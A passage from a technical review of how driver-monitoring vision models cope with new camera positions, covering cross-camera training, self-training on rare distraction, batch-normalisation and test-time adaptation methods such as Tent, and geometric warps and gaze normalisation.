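The distance in the table needs care. It combines the length of the shift between two cameras, $\lVert t\rVert$, with the angle of rotation between them, $\theta$:

$$d=\sqrt{\lVert t\rVert^2+\theta^2}$$

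Adding a length to an angle makes the result depend on the units. In metres and radians, moving a camera by 1 m counts as much as turning it by 57 degrees, but in centimetres the rotation would hardly count. Ponbagavathi and colleagues don't state their units. If they used metres and radians, the ceiling camera's value of 3.28 implies a shift of at least 0.93 m, and a shift of 1 m would mean a rotation of 179 degrees. The camera would then face almost the opposite way, which fits the label "back" that *TransDARC* gives one of the infrared cameras. It would see a different side of the driver, so there would be no gradual loss of accuracy with distance to explain. In any case, four test views are too few to show that the measure predicts accuracy.

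The comparison between networks suggests that pre-training helps less than one might expect. VideoSwin, a video network pre-trained on clips of human actions and then fully retrained on the mirror view, averaged 26.4% on the new views, level with DINOv2 before masking. CLIP with the same probe reached 25.3%, although it was 13 points behind DINOv2 on the training view. Four methods that insert extra trainable parts into CLIP scored between 19.0% and 24.5%. All these scores are well above the 6.7% of I3D, an older video network, but even the best is an error rate of almost three in four.

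Ponbagavathi and colleagues also measured how clearly the features form separate clusters for each camera, using a silhouette score that falls as the clusters mix. Raw DINOv2 features scored 0.24 and gave 17.0% accuracy with a linear probe. One of the modified CLIP networks scored 0.06, but its accuracy was only two points higher. Another had nearly the same silhouette score as that network but was more than five points more accurate. Mixing the cameras' features doesn't guarantee that pictures of the same activity end up together, the same problem that the swapped mirrors caused for feature alignment.

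Language might be a better anchor, because a description such as "the driver opens a bottle" is the same for every camera. *Vision-language Models for Driver Monitoring Systems* (2026) generates descriptions from Drive&Act's finest level of labels to train and test models that relate images to text. CLIP, whose pre-training used text, offers some early but mixed evidence. With the best probe, its features were one point less accurate on new views than those of DINOv2, which learned without text. With the three simpler probes, they were more accurate, by up to four points.

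### Several labelled cameras

In *Cross-Camera Distracted Driver Classification through Feature Disentanglement and Contrastive Learning*, Bianco, Celona and Napoletano (2024) train their network, DBMNet, on images from three of the four cameras in 100-Driver and test it on the fourth. DBMNet estimates which training camera an image most resembles and adjusts the features accordingly.

A small image network, GhostNet, first turns the picture into a feature vector $\mathbf f$. A view classifier reads $\mathbf f$ and outputs a probability $p_v$ for each training camera. Each camera also has a learned *view query* $\mathbf q_v$, a list of multipliers with one entry per feature. DBMNet averages the queries using the probabilities as weights, then multiplies each feature by its entry:

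$$\mathbf w=\sum_v p_v\,\mathbf q_v,\qquad \hat{\mathbf f}=\mathbf w\odot\mathbf f$$

Suppose the multiplier for some feature is 1.5 on camera 1 and 0.2 on camera 2. If the view classifier gives a picture a 70% chance of coming from camera 1 and a 30% chance of coming from camera 2, the feature's multiplier for that picture is 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 1.11. An action classifier then uses the adjusted features $\hat{\mathbf f}$.

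Two further losses shape the features, and each needs three pictures at a time. The first picture might show a driver drinking, seen by camera 1. The second shows the same action from a different camera, and the third a different action from the same camera. Writing $D$ for the distance between feature vectors, the losses are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{action}}=\delta+D(\hat{\mathbf f},\hat{\mathbf f}_{\text{same action}})-D(\hat{\mathbf f},\hat{\mathbf f}_{\text{same camera}})$$

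$$\mathcal L_{\text{view}}=\delta+D(\mathbf f,\mathbf f_{\text{same camera}})-D(\mathbf f,\mathbf f_{\text{same action}})$$

In the usual form of this *triplet loss*, negative values count as zero, so with the margin $\delta=1$ that Bianco and colleagues use, the action loss is zero once the picture of the same action is closer than the other by at least 1. The view loss makes the camera easy to recognise from $\mathbf f$, so that the network can choose suitable multipliers, while the action loss makes the adjusted features depend on the action rather than on the camera.

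For a new camera, the multipliers are a weighted average of those for the training cameras, so the design can interpolate to a position between them but has no specific mechanism for a position outside them. The daytime results are consistent with this. The table compares DBMNet with the plain GhostNet, trained on the same three cameras without view queries or triplet losses, and with DGCCL, a much larger network built on CLIP's image encoder.

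| Camera left out of training | GhostNet, day | DBMNet, day | DGCCL, day | GhostNet, night | DBMNet, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (front left) | 21.5% | 32.4% | 33.4% | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| 2 (front) | 57.9% | 62.5% | 69.0% | 47.1% | 49.2% |
| 3 (front right) | 33.8% | 51.0% | 51.5% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| 4 (right side) | 8.9% | 11.3% | 10.8% | 4.9% | 8.6% |

By day, accuracy is highest on cameras 2 and 3, which both have training cameras on either side. DBMNet reaches 62.5% on camera 2, not far below the 68% of the ResNet-50 trained on that camera, though the networks differ. Most of DBMNet's accuracy there comes from having neighbouring cameras in the training data, since the plain network already reaches 57.9%. On camera 4, DBMNet reaches 11.3%, compared with 77.3% for a network trained on that camera. Camera 4's images therefore contain enough information to classify most actions,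 but features learned from the other three cameras don't transfer to it. The pattern is less consistent at night, when camera 3 does worse than camera 1 despite lying between two training cameras.

The errors on camera 4 look like the earlier face-crop problem. Bianco and colleagues report that "looking left" and "reaching behind" were the most common predictions there, even when wrong. From the right side, the driver's right cheek is visible when the driver faces the road. On the front cameras, a visible right cheek mostly means that the driver has turned left. This may not be the whole explanation, but multiplying features by fixed amounts is unlikely to correct errors that arise because the same visual cue means something different from another viewpoint.

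DGCCL beats DBMNet on three of the four daytime cameras. DBMNet does better at night in the published comparison, with a 15-point lead on camera 1, but that lead is doubtful. DGCCL has the same two figures on night cameras 1 and 3 (17.09% for its first guess and 37.08% for its first five), so one pair is probably a copying error.

Celona, Bianco and Napoletano (2026), the journal version under the same title, adds several newer networks. Swin-T, a general-purpose image network with no special treatment of viewpoint, scored 24.1% on daytime camera 4, more than double DBMNet's figure. It also had the highest average over all the tests, at 29.6% against 26.8%. Better general features may therefore help more with a distant camera than view queries do. However, Swin-T and DGCCL both need too much computing power to run on the small processor board that Celona and colleagues used to represent in-car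 hardware.

Even the 11.3% is somewhat inflated, because the researchers compared settings for the two triplet losses on camera 4 itself. Halving the weight of the view loss lowered accuracy on that camera to 5.7%, below that of the plain network.

DBMNet's evidence that the camera information is gone comes from a simple classifier that tries to identify the camera from the features by picking the nearest class average. For the model trained on cameras 1 to 3, its accuracy fell from 71% before the adjustment to 35% after it, close to the 33% expected from guessing. But DBMNet's view classifier identifies the camera from the unadjusted features 98.5% of the time, averaged over the four training rounds. The nearest-average classifier therefore misses a lot of the camera information in the unadjusted features, so its failure on the adjusted features is weak evidence that the information is gone.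 As with a weak discriminator in adversarial training, the remedy is to train a stronger classifier on the frozen features.

A harder test used three other data sets of distracted drivers, all filmed from roughly the position of camera 4. The model trained on cameras 1 to 3 scored 7.7%, 10.5% and 9.9% on them. These sets contain only ten classes, so guessing at random among the ten would score about as well.

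For a warning system, the type of error also matters. Bianco and colleagues write that DBMNet often classifies normal driving as a distraction, which would produce false alarms. On night camera 3, it also frequently labelled distracted drivers as driving normally.

### Synchronised views and a change of sensor

C2UDA, the method of Bhalla and colleagues, has two phases. The first is contrastive learning on infrared video from three Drive&Act cameras, at the right (V1), left (V2) and front (V3) of the cabin. The recordings are synchronised, so an annotator who labels a moment once has labelled it for all three. For each clip $i$ in a training batch, the contrastive loss is

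$$\mathcal L_i=-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(i,j)/T}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{\,\text{sim}(i,k)/T}}$$

Here $P(i)$ is the set of other clips, from any camera, that show the same activity as clip $i$, and $\text{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of two clips' features. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose a batch contains clip $i$, one other clip of the same activity and one of a different activity. If their similarities to clip $i$ are 0.9 and 0.5, and $T$ is 0.1, the fraction is 0.98 and the loss is close to zero. If both similarities are 0.9, the fraction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69.

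The second phase uses labelled infrared video and unlabelled colour video from V1 to adapt the network from infrared to colour by matching features. The viewpoints can match only approximately, because the Kinect that records colour is separate from the infrared camera. The table shows accuracy with MViT, which did better than the other video network on V4, the unseen camera that films from the back of the cabin.

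| Training | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 (unseen) | Colour, V1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 labels only | 89.0% | 22.3% | 34.6% | 21.7% | 42.0% |
| Sensor adaptation only | 90.0% | 21.2% | 35.2% | 21.6% | 88.7% |
| Contrastive learning only | 90.0% | 84.2% | 80.9% | 38.6% | 37.1% |
| Both phases | 89.4% | 84.9% | 85.2% | 38.9% | 89.3% |

Each training phase improves accuracy only for the change it trains on. Adapting to the colour sensor doesn't improve accuracy on the unseen view, and comparing views doesn't improve accuracy on colour. Training on three views raises accuracy on V2 and V3 above 80%, which supports the claim about training cameras. It also raises accuracy on V4 from 21.7% to 38.6%, but that is still less than half the accuracy on the training cameras. All three training cameras film from the front or sides, so V4 tests a position outside their range. The experiment doesn't test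 an unseen camera within that range.

The contrastive loss may explain little of the improvement on V2 and V3. The contrastive model was trained on clips from those cameras with their activity labels, while the V1-only model received no clips from them. The comparison lacks a control model trained in the ordinary way on the pooled labelled clips from all three views. The loss formula requires only that two clips show the same activity, not the same moment, so separate recordings from each camera would satisfy it equally well, though each recording would need to be labelled.

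Bhalla and colleagues claim in their abstract that their full method gains almost 50% on colour video over contrastive learning alone, and up to 5% over adaptation alone. The 50% figure is correct in percentage points, but the contrastive baseline was not trained on colour video. The 5% figure doesn't match their results on Drive&Act, where the full method's advantage on colour is 0.6 points with MViT and 0.8 with VideoSwin. On V4, the full method and the contrastive phase alone differ by at most two points, and the full method is slightly worse with VideoSwin.

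Their scores are also hard to compare with those of other studies. As noted earlier, the same drivers may appear in training and testing, so the network could use their clothes and habits. Synchronised recording can also leak information, because a test clip from V4 may show the same moment as a training clip from V1. VideoSwin was 87.5% accurate on V1 here, compared with 72.9% on the mirror view in the study by Ponbagavathi and colleagues, which follows the official protocol. The different camera and leakage could each explain some of the difference.

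A last experiment tested the trained networks on DAD, another data set of drivers, without further training. The full method with MViT scored 24.9%, up from 9.9% for the V1-only model. *Real-Time Driver Monitoring Systems through Modality and View Analysis* (2022) notes that DAD's test labels record only whether the person is driving or doing something else. With two labels, guessing would give 50%, and the top-five accuracy that Bhalla and colleagues also report would always be 100%, so it is unclear what the 24.9% measures.

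### Evidence that only some cameras record

Even if a method achieved complete invariance, it would lose useful information, because features that are the same on every camera can contain only what every camera records. Wang and colleagues found that camera 4 worked well for recognising a driver operating the navigation system, which the other three could hardly distinguish. Camera 1 was best for recognising yawning, while cameras 3 and 4 did poorly. Features that match on all four cameras would have to discard the evidence for both actions.

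Using the cameras together avoids this. Wang and colleagues trained one network per camera and averaged the predictions from cameras 1 and 4, which raised accuracy by 8.1 and 8.5 points with two of the networks they tried. Adding a third or fourth camera helped little and sometimes hurt. A car with a single camera can't benefit, but a developer who builds one model for several camera positions could keep the features that suit each position, as long as the model receives the camera's position as an input.

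The leave-one-camera-out scores also don't measure the full effect of a change of vehicle, because the same vehicles appear in training and testing. Wang and colleagues tested the opposite case, keeping the camera in the same nominal position and changing the type of vehicle. A ResNet-50 trained on camera 1 in saloon cars was 36.2% accurate on camera 1 in SUVs and 5.2% accurate in a van, barely above guessing. They suggest that saloon interiors are more like those of SUVs than those of vans. Recording several views in one car would not prepare a network for the van.

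## Self-training and adaptation during use

When a manufacturer installs a model in a vehicle that was not in its training data, the new camera provides plenty of images but no labels. Self-training uses the model's own predictions as labels. This can improve a model that is already mostly correct, but it can also make a model stop detecting a rare state such as distraction, even as overall accuracy rises.

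### The cluster assumption

Self-training relies on the *cluster assumption* that images of one class lie close together in feature space, with few images between classes. Rigollet notes in *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption* that this can also be read as requiring the classifier's decision boundary to pass through sparse regions.

The two main training losses both push the boundary towards such regions. Suppose a model with two classes gives each image a score $z$ and a probability $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$ of distraction. A *pseudo-label* is the model's own prediction, used as if it were the true label, so the pseudo-label loss is minus the log probability of whichever class the model already favours. Entropy minimisation needs no explicit label. It lowers the uncertainty of the prediction,

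$$H=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p),\qquad -\frac{dH}{dz}=z\,p\,(1-p)$$

The second formula shows that a training step on entropy raises positive scores and lowers negative ones, as the pseudo-label loss does. Both losses move each image further from the boundary on the side where it already is, so the boundary tends to settle where there are few images. The pseudo-label loss pushes hardest right at the boundary, and the entropy loss at about 82% confidence. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) credits a 2013 paper by Dong-Hyun Lee with the argument that the two losses are equivalent.

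Neither loss uses the true label, so a cluster that starts with the wrong label keeps it. In the earlier mirror-camera example, self-training would make the model more confident that a frontal face means "road". Drowsiness detection has a different problem because eye closure has no gap where the decision boundary could settle.

### Self-training with a teacher

The usual procedure uses two copies of the source-trained network, a teacher and a student:

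1. The teacher predicts labels for a batch of unlabelled target images.
2. The software discards predictions below a confidence threshold, such as 90%.
3. The student trains to reproduce the remaining predictions, often on distorted versions of the images.
4. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's, $\theta_T\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta_T+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_S$, and the cycle repeats.

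With $\alpha=0.999$, the teacher is roughly an average of the last 1,000 students, so one bad batch hardly changes it, but a mistake that recurs in every batch still affects it. In *AR-TTA*, Sójka, Twardowski and colleagues (2023) compared a teacher with a model that used its own pseudo-labels, both without a threshold. The teacher's accuracy was 75.7% on artificially corrupted images and 71.1% on driving images, compared with 75.5% and 71.3% for the other model, so averaging made no clear difference.

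### When distraction is rare

Suppose 5% of frames show distraction, and on the new camera the model catches 40% of them with a 5% false-alarm rate. In 10,000 frames it produces these pseudo-labels:

| | Pseudo-label "distracted" | Pseudo-label "attentive" |
|---|---|---|
| 500 distracted frames | 200 | 300 |
| 9,500 attentive frames | 475 | 9,025 |

About 92% of the pseudo-labels are right, which looks good. But only 200 of the 675 "distracted" ones are right, or 30%.

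What the student learns depends on how closely it fits the pseudo-labels. If it reproduces every one, it keeps the same 40% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate as before. Self-training is supposed to do better by giving similar frames the same label. In the ideal case for the cluster assumption, distracted frames form one cluster, attentive frames form another, and the labeling mistakes fall at random within each. The student then gives each cluster its majority label. Because 60% of the labels in the distracted cluster are "attentive", the student labels that whole cluster "attentive". Its accuracy rises from 92% to 95%, but it no longer detects any distraction.

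If the original model had caught 60% of distracted frames instead of 40%, the same vote would have produced a perfect detector. Real frames don't separate as cleanly and may form several clusters. A model that catches most phones held to the ear but misses most phones in the lap would probably get better at detecting phones at the ear and worse at detecting phones in the lap.

A confidence threshold helps if the model is less confident in its wrong labels than in its right ones. Suppose the threshold keeps half of the correct detections, a tenth of the false alarms, half of the misses and 90% of the correct "attentive" labels. Then 68% of the remaining "distracted" labels are right. But the remaining distracted frames have 100 right labels and 150 wrong ones, so a majority vote still labels them "attentive". The threshold also reduces "distracted" to under 2% of the training labels.

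Class balancing helps more. Weighting each "distracted" label about 14 times as much as an "attentive" one gives the two classes equal total weight. The vote is then about 2,760 to 300 for "distracted" in the distracted cluster and about 9,000 to 6,600 for "attentive" in the attentive cluster, so both clusters get the correct label. In general, a balanced vote labels a cluster "distracted" if the teacher flagged a larger share of its frames than of all frames, which here is 6.75%.

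That rule can increase false alarms when there are several kinds of attentive frames. Suppose 950 of the 9,500 attentive frames are mirror checks and the teacher flags 30% of them, which accounts for 285 of the 475 false alarms. The balanced student labels every mirror check "distracted", and the false-alarm rate doubles from 5% to 10%. Even in an hour with no distraction, the teacher will usually flag some kind of attentive frame more often than average, and balancing makes the student label all frames of that kind "distracted".

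### Recomputing the normalisation statistics

Another method leaves the learned weights alone. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each feature channel:

$$\hat x=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

Training fixes the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ and stores the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the source features. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. To adapt the network, the software replaces the stored mean and variance with those computed from the target images. This matches features after training instead of during it, and requires neither labels nor gradients.

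Burns and Steinhardt explain that recomputing a network's batch-normalisation statistics on the new images exactly undoes a change of camera if the change turns every activation $x$ in a channel into $ax+b$, with the same $a$ and $b$ for all images and all positions in the image. Slight blur, lower contrast or a weaker infrared lamp could come close to this. On ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photographs with added noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts, new statistics raised accuracy from 38.1% to 46.9% and cut the calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) from 12.0% to 5.2%. On CIFAR-10-C, a similar benchmark of small pictures, accuracy rose from 72.3% to 83.6%. The method takes little computation and is worth trying when the sensor or lighting changes but the camera stays in the same place.

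Moving a camera changes different parts of the image in different ways, so correcting a channel's overall mean can cause errors. Burns and Steinhardt give the example of a channel with two positions, only one of which is informative. In the informative position, the two classes centre on 2 and 6, and the classifier separates them at 4. The other position also averages 4. If a black border sets the uninformative position to zero, the classifier still works, but the channel's mean falls from 4 to 2. Restoring the old mean adds 2 to both positions, which moves the lower class from 2 to 4, onto the boundary, and half of that class is misclassified.

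The effect is large on real pictures. When Burns and Steinhardt blacked out everything except the central quarter of each image, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 65.0%, and recomputing the statistics lowered it further, to 52.5%. On TinyImageNet, which has more classes, the figures were 22.6% and 11.8%. They didn't test a moved camera, but moving a camera closely resembles this change. From the rear-view mirror, for example, the face may fill less of the frame and a dark door panel more, which shifts the average although the features of the face haven't changed in the same way. They also cite work in which recomputing the statistics didn't help much on ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed from unusual viewpoints.

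Class frequencies matter here too, as in the earlier example, where re-centring the data put about 31% of one class on the wrong side of zero. When the target images contained only one class, accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 fell below 50%. Leaving the last 16 of the network's 37 normalisation layers unchanged prevented most of the drop in accuracy, presumably because early layers respond to edges and colours and later ones to the class itself.

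### Tent and its successors

*Tent* (2020) combined new statistics with entropy minimisation and became the standard method for adapting a model while it is in use. For each incoming batch, the software does the following:

1. It normalises the features with the batch's own mean and variance.
2. It computes the average entropy of the predictions.
3. It takes one gradient step on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to lower that entropy, leaving all other weights fixed.
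4. It keeps the new $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for the next batch.

The objective's weakness is that a model can reach the lowest possible entropy, zero, by labelling every frame "attentive" with complete certainty. Later methods try to avoid this solution. EATA, as Liang and colleagues describe it, updates only on confident, non-redundant images, and SAR looks for weights where the entropy changes little if the weights change. CoTTA uses a teacher and resets randomly chosen weights to their source values. SHOT-IM rewards confident predictions that vary across classes, which suits a shuffled test set better than motorway driving, where the driver may be attentive in nearly every frame.

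### Why a car is a hard setting

Even if regulators would approve software that changes itself, the data available in a car is poorly suited to adapting a model. At 30 frames a second, a typical batch of 64 frames covers about two seconds, so the frames are nearly identical, show one driver, and usually belong to one class.

Normalising a batch with its own statistics can remove the signal that a driver is distracted. Suppose a feature that measures how far the head is turned has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the source data, and scores about 3 when a driver looks down at a phone. Normalising with the stored source statistics keeps the score near 3. But if the driver looks down throughout the batch, the batch mean is also about 3, and subtracting it leaves about 0, the value for a driver facing the road.

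Averaging over a longer period avoids this but could hide drowsiness. A running average that moves 1% of the way towards each new batch of 64 frames replaces half of its old value in about two and a half minutes. A driver may take half an hour to become drowsy, and by then the average would have adapted to half-closed eyes.

Nothing later corrects the model when it misses a driver's glance at a phone, because the miss usually has no consequences and leaves no label. When another person drives, the model is still adapted to the previous driver.

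### Experiments on correlated streams

Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *NOTE*, measured the effect of order alone by presenting the same corrupted images either shuffled or with images of the same class close together. Both their team and Sójka and colleagues also tested on driving images in roughly their natural order. The table gives error rates, with each team's own method in the last column.

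| Test images | No adaptation | Tent | Own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C, shuffled | 42.3% | 18.8% | 20.1% |
| CIFAR10-C, grouped by class | 42.3% | 76.4% | 21.1% |
| KITTI, real driving with simulated rain | 12.3% | 39.6% | 10.9% |
| CLAD-C, real driving | 18.7% | 28.5% | 16.3% |
| SHIFT-C, simulated driving | 6.5% | 17.3% | 5.2% |
| SHIFT-C, all classes counted equally | 10.5% | 42.4% | 9.8% |

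Tent more than halves the error on shuffled frames but increases it in every other row. A developer who tested only on shuffled frames would confidently choose Tent.

Much of the damage comes from the normalisation. Recomputing the normalisation statistics alone, without the entropy step, gave an error of 35.4% on KITTI and 28.9% on CLAD-C. The entropy step then hurts the rarer classes. On SHIFT-C, it raised the overall error by 2.4 points, but it raised the error with all classes weighted equally by 12.3 points.

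The repairs work mainly by relying on the source statistics again. Gong and colleagues replace each normalisation layer with one that keeps the stored source statistics unless a single image's statistics differ strongly from them. This layer has to be in place during source training. The layer alone reduced the error on class-grouped pictures from 42.3% to 24.6%, without any learning from the stream. Adding a small memory of past frames, balanced by predicted class, reduced it to 21.1%. Sójka and colleagues blend stored and new statistics according to how much the two differ, which raised their method's accuracy on CLAD-C from 71.1% to 83.8%. Their full method also mixes in 2,000 stored source images with true labels.

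A memory balanced by predicted class has the weakness described above when a state is rare, because it stores a missed distraction as "attentive". The gains on driving images are also small. On KITTI, error fell from 12.3% to 10.9%, a drop smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

Some methods degrade less. *ActMAD* (2022) aligns activation statistics in an object detector. The researchers simulated a parked car by repeatedly feeding the detector the same batch. Its performance dropped slightly, then recovered once the images varied again. They suggest skipping updates when a batch is too uniform, but in a vehicle cabin, where images vary little, that rule would skip most updates.

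### Where the methods stand in 2025 and 2026

Newer tests use real video. Alhuwaider, Alfarra and colleagues (2025), in *ADVMEM*, built a benchmark from clips that each follow one object, then added corruptions. On shuffled frames, the error was 62.4% without adaptation, 46.8% with Tent and 39.3% with SHOT-IM. When the frames of each clip arrived in order, SHOT-IM's error rose to nearly 95%, while the error of RoTTA, a teacher-based method with a balanced memory, was around 50%. But RoTTA's error also rose, from 27.6% to 66.8%, when the researchers filled batches of CIFAR-10-C with copies to imitate the near-duplicate frames in video, compared with 44.1% for no adaptation.

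Amar and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, address the narrowing of predictions directly. Their method, SCALAR, keeps the last 1,024 predictions and rescales them so that each class has a chosen share of the total (equal by default). The model then trains partly on the rescaled predictions. On the standard ImageNet-C stream, where all classes are equally common, SCALAR's error was 36.1%, compared with 38.1% for the same system without rescaling and 55.8% with no adaptation.

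The gain from SCALAR is much larger when adaptation is unstable. In one test on a long stream dominated by 50 of 1,000 classes, EATA's error rose from 58.1% on the first pass to 78.6% on the fifth. With SCALAR, it stayed near 49%. EATA's collapse was partly due to the learning rate, which was 30 times the rate at which it had been stable in another test in the same paper. A developer would choose a lower rate, but without target labels it is hard to know how low is enough.

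When the other 950 classes were completely absent and adaptation was stable, equal shares raised EATA's error on the fifth pass from 44.2% to 48.7%, while the correct shares lowered it to 42.6%. A driver monitor is closer to this case, because 1,024 predictions at 30 frames a second cover 34 seconds, and most such windows contain no distraction. The correct share for distraction is therefore near zero or, occasionally, large, and choosing between them would require already knowing whether the driver was distracted.

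Amar and Lindenbaum also track the effective number of classes in recent predictions, which is the exponential of the entropy of the average prediction. With a thousand classes, a fall in this number is a useful sign of trouble. With two classes and 5% distraction, it is 1.22 when the model is working properly and 1 after a total collapse. An attentive driver also produces a value of 1, so the number can't distinguish that case from a collapse.

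Networks pre-trained on images and text seem less likely to collapse. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) finds that most methods for adapting CLIP stay stable on correlated streams but are about as accurate as the unadapted model. Two methods that predict a whole batch jointly gained from the correlation. For recognising actions in video, *Test-Time Adaptation via Dual Distillation for Videos Under Severe Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a vision-language model as an anchor and improves on earlier adaptation methods by up to 3.8 percentage points. A gain of that size would recover less than a tenth of the 47 to 61 points that Ponbagavathi and colleagues lost by changing the view.

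Adaptation also takes time, but safety warnings can't be delayed. *Tempora* (2026) tested methods on ImageNet-C under 240 combinations of corruption and time limit. Tent did worse than no adaptation in 63 combinations, and SAR did worse in 109. Recomputing statistics, which needs no gradient step, did worse in only 17.

These experiments change the weather, the image quality or the source of the video, and none isolates a change of camera position. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detection, lists new cameras as a shift that often appears only once a detector is in use, and says test-time adaptation for detectors has barely been explored. In driver monitoring, *Calibration-Free EEG-based Driver Drowsiness Detection with Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) adapts to each new driver, but uses electrical brain signals instead of images.

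When the camera hasn't moved and its images look only slightly different, the evidence favours computing new normalisation statistics once, from many drivers, and then freezing them. A model whose camera has moved needs information from outside its own predictions, such as the geometry of the new camera. *IntriAdapt* (2026) uses known intrinsics in this way to adapt networks that estimate depth and shape.

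## Correcting for known camera geometry and rendering new views

When a camera changes, engineers can measure the cause of the resulting domain shift, which is rarely possible for other kinds of shift, such as a change in how drivers dress or behave. If they know the camera's intrinsics and extrinsics and the depth of a point in the cabin, the projection formula gives the exact place where that point will appear in the image. Corrections based on this formula need no target labels and often no target images. They fail where the depth is unknown or where the old camera recorded nothing.

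### What a single warp can undo

The earlier formula for a turned camera also covers a change of lens if a second matrix, $K'$, holds the new camera's focal lengths and principal point:

$$\mathbf{x}'\simeq K' R K^{-1}\,\mathbf{x}$$

The formula is exact if the optical centre hasn't moved and software has removed the lens distortion. An engineer can use it to warp the labelled source images to the new view and retrain the model, or to warp each new image back to the old view and keep the model unchanged.

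When the camera moves sideways, the shift needed to correct each point in the image depends on that point's depth. The table assumes a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a move of 10 cm. Its last column shows the error left if software shifts the whole image by the correct amount for the eyes.

| Part of the scene | Depth | Correct shift | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip of the nose | 0.67 m | 149 pixels | 6 pixels |
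| Eyes | 0.70 m | 143 pixels | 0 |
| Ears | 0.80 m | 125 pixels | 18 pixels |
| Headrest | 1.10 m | 91 pixels | 52 pixels |

A single warp can correct a translation only for points on one plane. If the plane has unit normal $\mathbf n$ and lies at distance $d$ from the old camera, and $R$ and $\mathbf t$ convert old camera coordinates to new ones, the warp is

$$\mathbf{x}'\simeq K'\left(R+\frac{\mathbf t\,\mathbf n^{\top}}{d}\right)K^{-1}\,\mathbf{x}$$

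The area around an eye is nearly flat. With 1 cm of relief, the error there is about 2 pixels, so a warp may be good enough for an eye crop even though it fails for the whole cabin. The errors grow in proportion to the distance the camera moves, so they are four times as large for a 40 cm move as for a 10 cm one.

### Gaze normalisation

Gaze normalisation warps each face crop so that it looks as if a standard virtual camera had taken it. *Recurrent CNN for 3D Gaze Estimation using Appearance and Shape Cues* (2018) gives the aim as a model that works whatever the original camera configuration. The usual procedure, as *Appearance-based Gaze Estimation With Deep Learning* (2021) and *ETH-XGaze* (2020) describe it, has five steps:

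1. Software finds landmarks on the face and fits a 3D face model to them, which gives the position and orientation of the head relative to the real camera.
2. It turns a virtual camera to point at the centre of the face and rolls it until its horizontal axis is parallel to the head's. Call this rotation $R$.
3. It scales the distance from its real value $d$ to a standard value $d_n$, using $S=\text{diag}(1,1,d_n/d)$.
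4. It warps the picture with $W=C_n\,S R\,C_r^{-1}$, where $C_r$ and $C_n$ are the intrinsics of the real and virtual cameras.
5. The network predicts a gaze direction $\mathbf g_n$ in the virtual camera's coordinates, and the software converts it back to the real camera's coordinates with $\mathbf g=R^{-1}\mathbf g_n$.

*ETH-XGaze*, a data set recorded from 18 camera positions, uses a standard distance of 300 mm, a focal length of 960 and crops of 448 by 448 pixels. If the focal length is in pixels, each crop covers a width of 14 cm at the face.

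*Appearance-Based Gaze Estimation in the Wild* (2015) explains the benefit by counting degrees of freedom. A head has six, three for position and three for orientation. Pointing the virtual camera at the face removes two, fixing the distance removes a third, and cancelling the roll removes a fourth. The network then has to handle only the head's horizontal and vertical angles to the line of sight.

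Early versions also multiplied the gaze label by $S$, as in *It's Written All Over Your Face* (2016). Later work dropped this step because scaling a picture doesn't change where the person is looking. Scaling the label causes problems when cameras are at different distances. With $d_n$ at 300 mm, a gaze 20 degrees to the side of the line of sight would get a label of 36 degrees if the face was 600 mm away, and 48 degrees if it was 900 mm away. Two nearly identical crops would then have different labels, so the preprocessing itself would create a conditional shift.

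The warp is exact for the rotation but only approximate for the distance. *MPIIGaze* (2017) states that a warp can compensate for scaling and rotation only if the eye region is assumed to be flat, and *Learning to Personalize in Appearance-Based Gaze Tracking* (2018) makes a similar assumption about the whole face. At 30 cm, the tip of the nose looks 11% larger relative to the eyes than if it were level with them, compared with 5% at 60 cm and 3% at 90 cm. Warping doesn't change these proportions, but the difference between the cameras at 60 cm and 90 cm is small. The loss of sharpness is probably a bigger problem. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, pupils 63 mm apart are 105 pixels apart at 60 cm and 70 pixels apart at 90 cm. Normalisation enlarges both gaps to about 202 pixels, but the 90 cm picture has less detail around the eyelids.

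Normalisation applies the earlier idea of labelling angles relative to the line of sight, but it doesn't supply the head angles that only the new camera records.

Any error in the extrinsics carries over into the result when the system converts the gaze angle into a region of the vehicle. A 5-degree error in the camera's stated orientation shifts the estimated gaze point by about 7 cm on a surface 80 cm away.

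*What Do You See in Vehicle?* reports that the usual procedure didn't improve accuracy in cars, and that taking the horizontal axis from the head gave unstable results at extreme head poses. The researchers instead use the real camera's horizontal axis. With $\mathbf z$ as the direction from the camera to the face, they compute $\mathbf y=\mathbf z\times(1,0,0)$ and then $\mathbf x=\mathbf y\times\mathbf z$. The crop no longer depends on a head-pose estimate, but a tilted head stays tilted in it. *MAGE* (2025) simplifies the procedure further, using only the camera's intrinsics and a box around the face. This avoids estimating depth, but corrects for distance only through the size of the box.

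The in-car data set behind *What Do You See in Vehicle?* can't be used to test how well normalisation works on a moved camera, because all 44,705 images of its 125 people come from one camera position behind the steering wheel. But its labels would be easy to reuse with other cameras. The researchers stuck numbered targets around the cabin and measured their 3D positions with a temporary depth camera. The driver-facing camera couldn't see the targets, so they linked the two cameras through a transparent chessboard placed between them. Each label is the direction from the face to a target, so a single rotation converts it to any other camera's coordinates. A label such as "left mirror" can't be converted into an angle unless somebody measures the car.

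### Body pose in a standard view

The same approach could work for activities such as reaching behind the seat. A network estimates the 3D positions of the driver's joints in camera coordinates, and the extrinsics convert each joint to vehicle coordinates:

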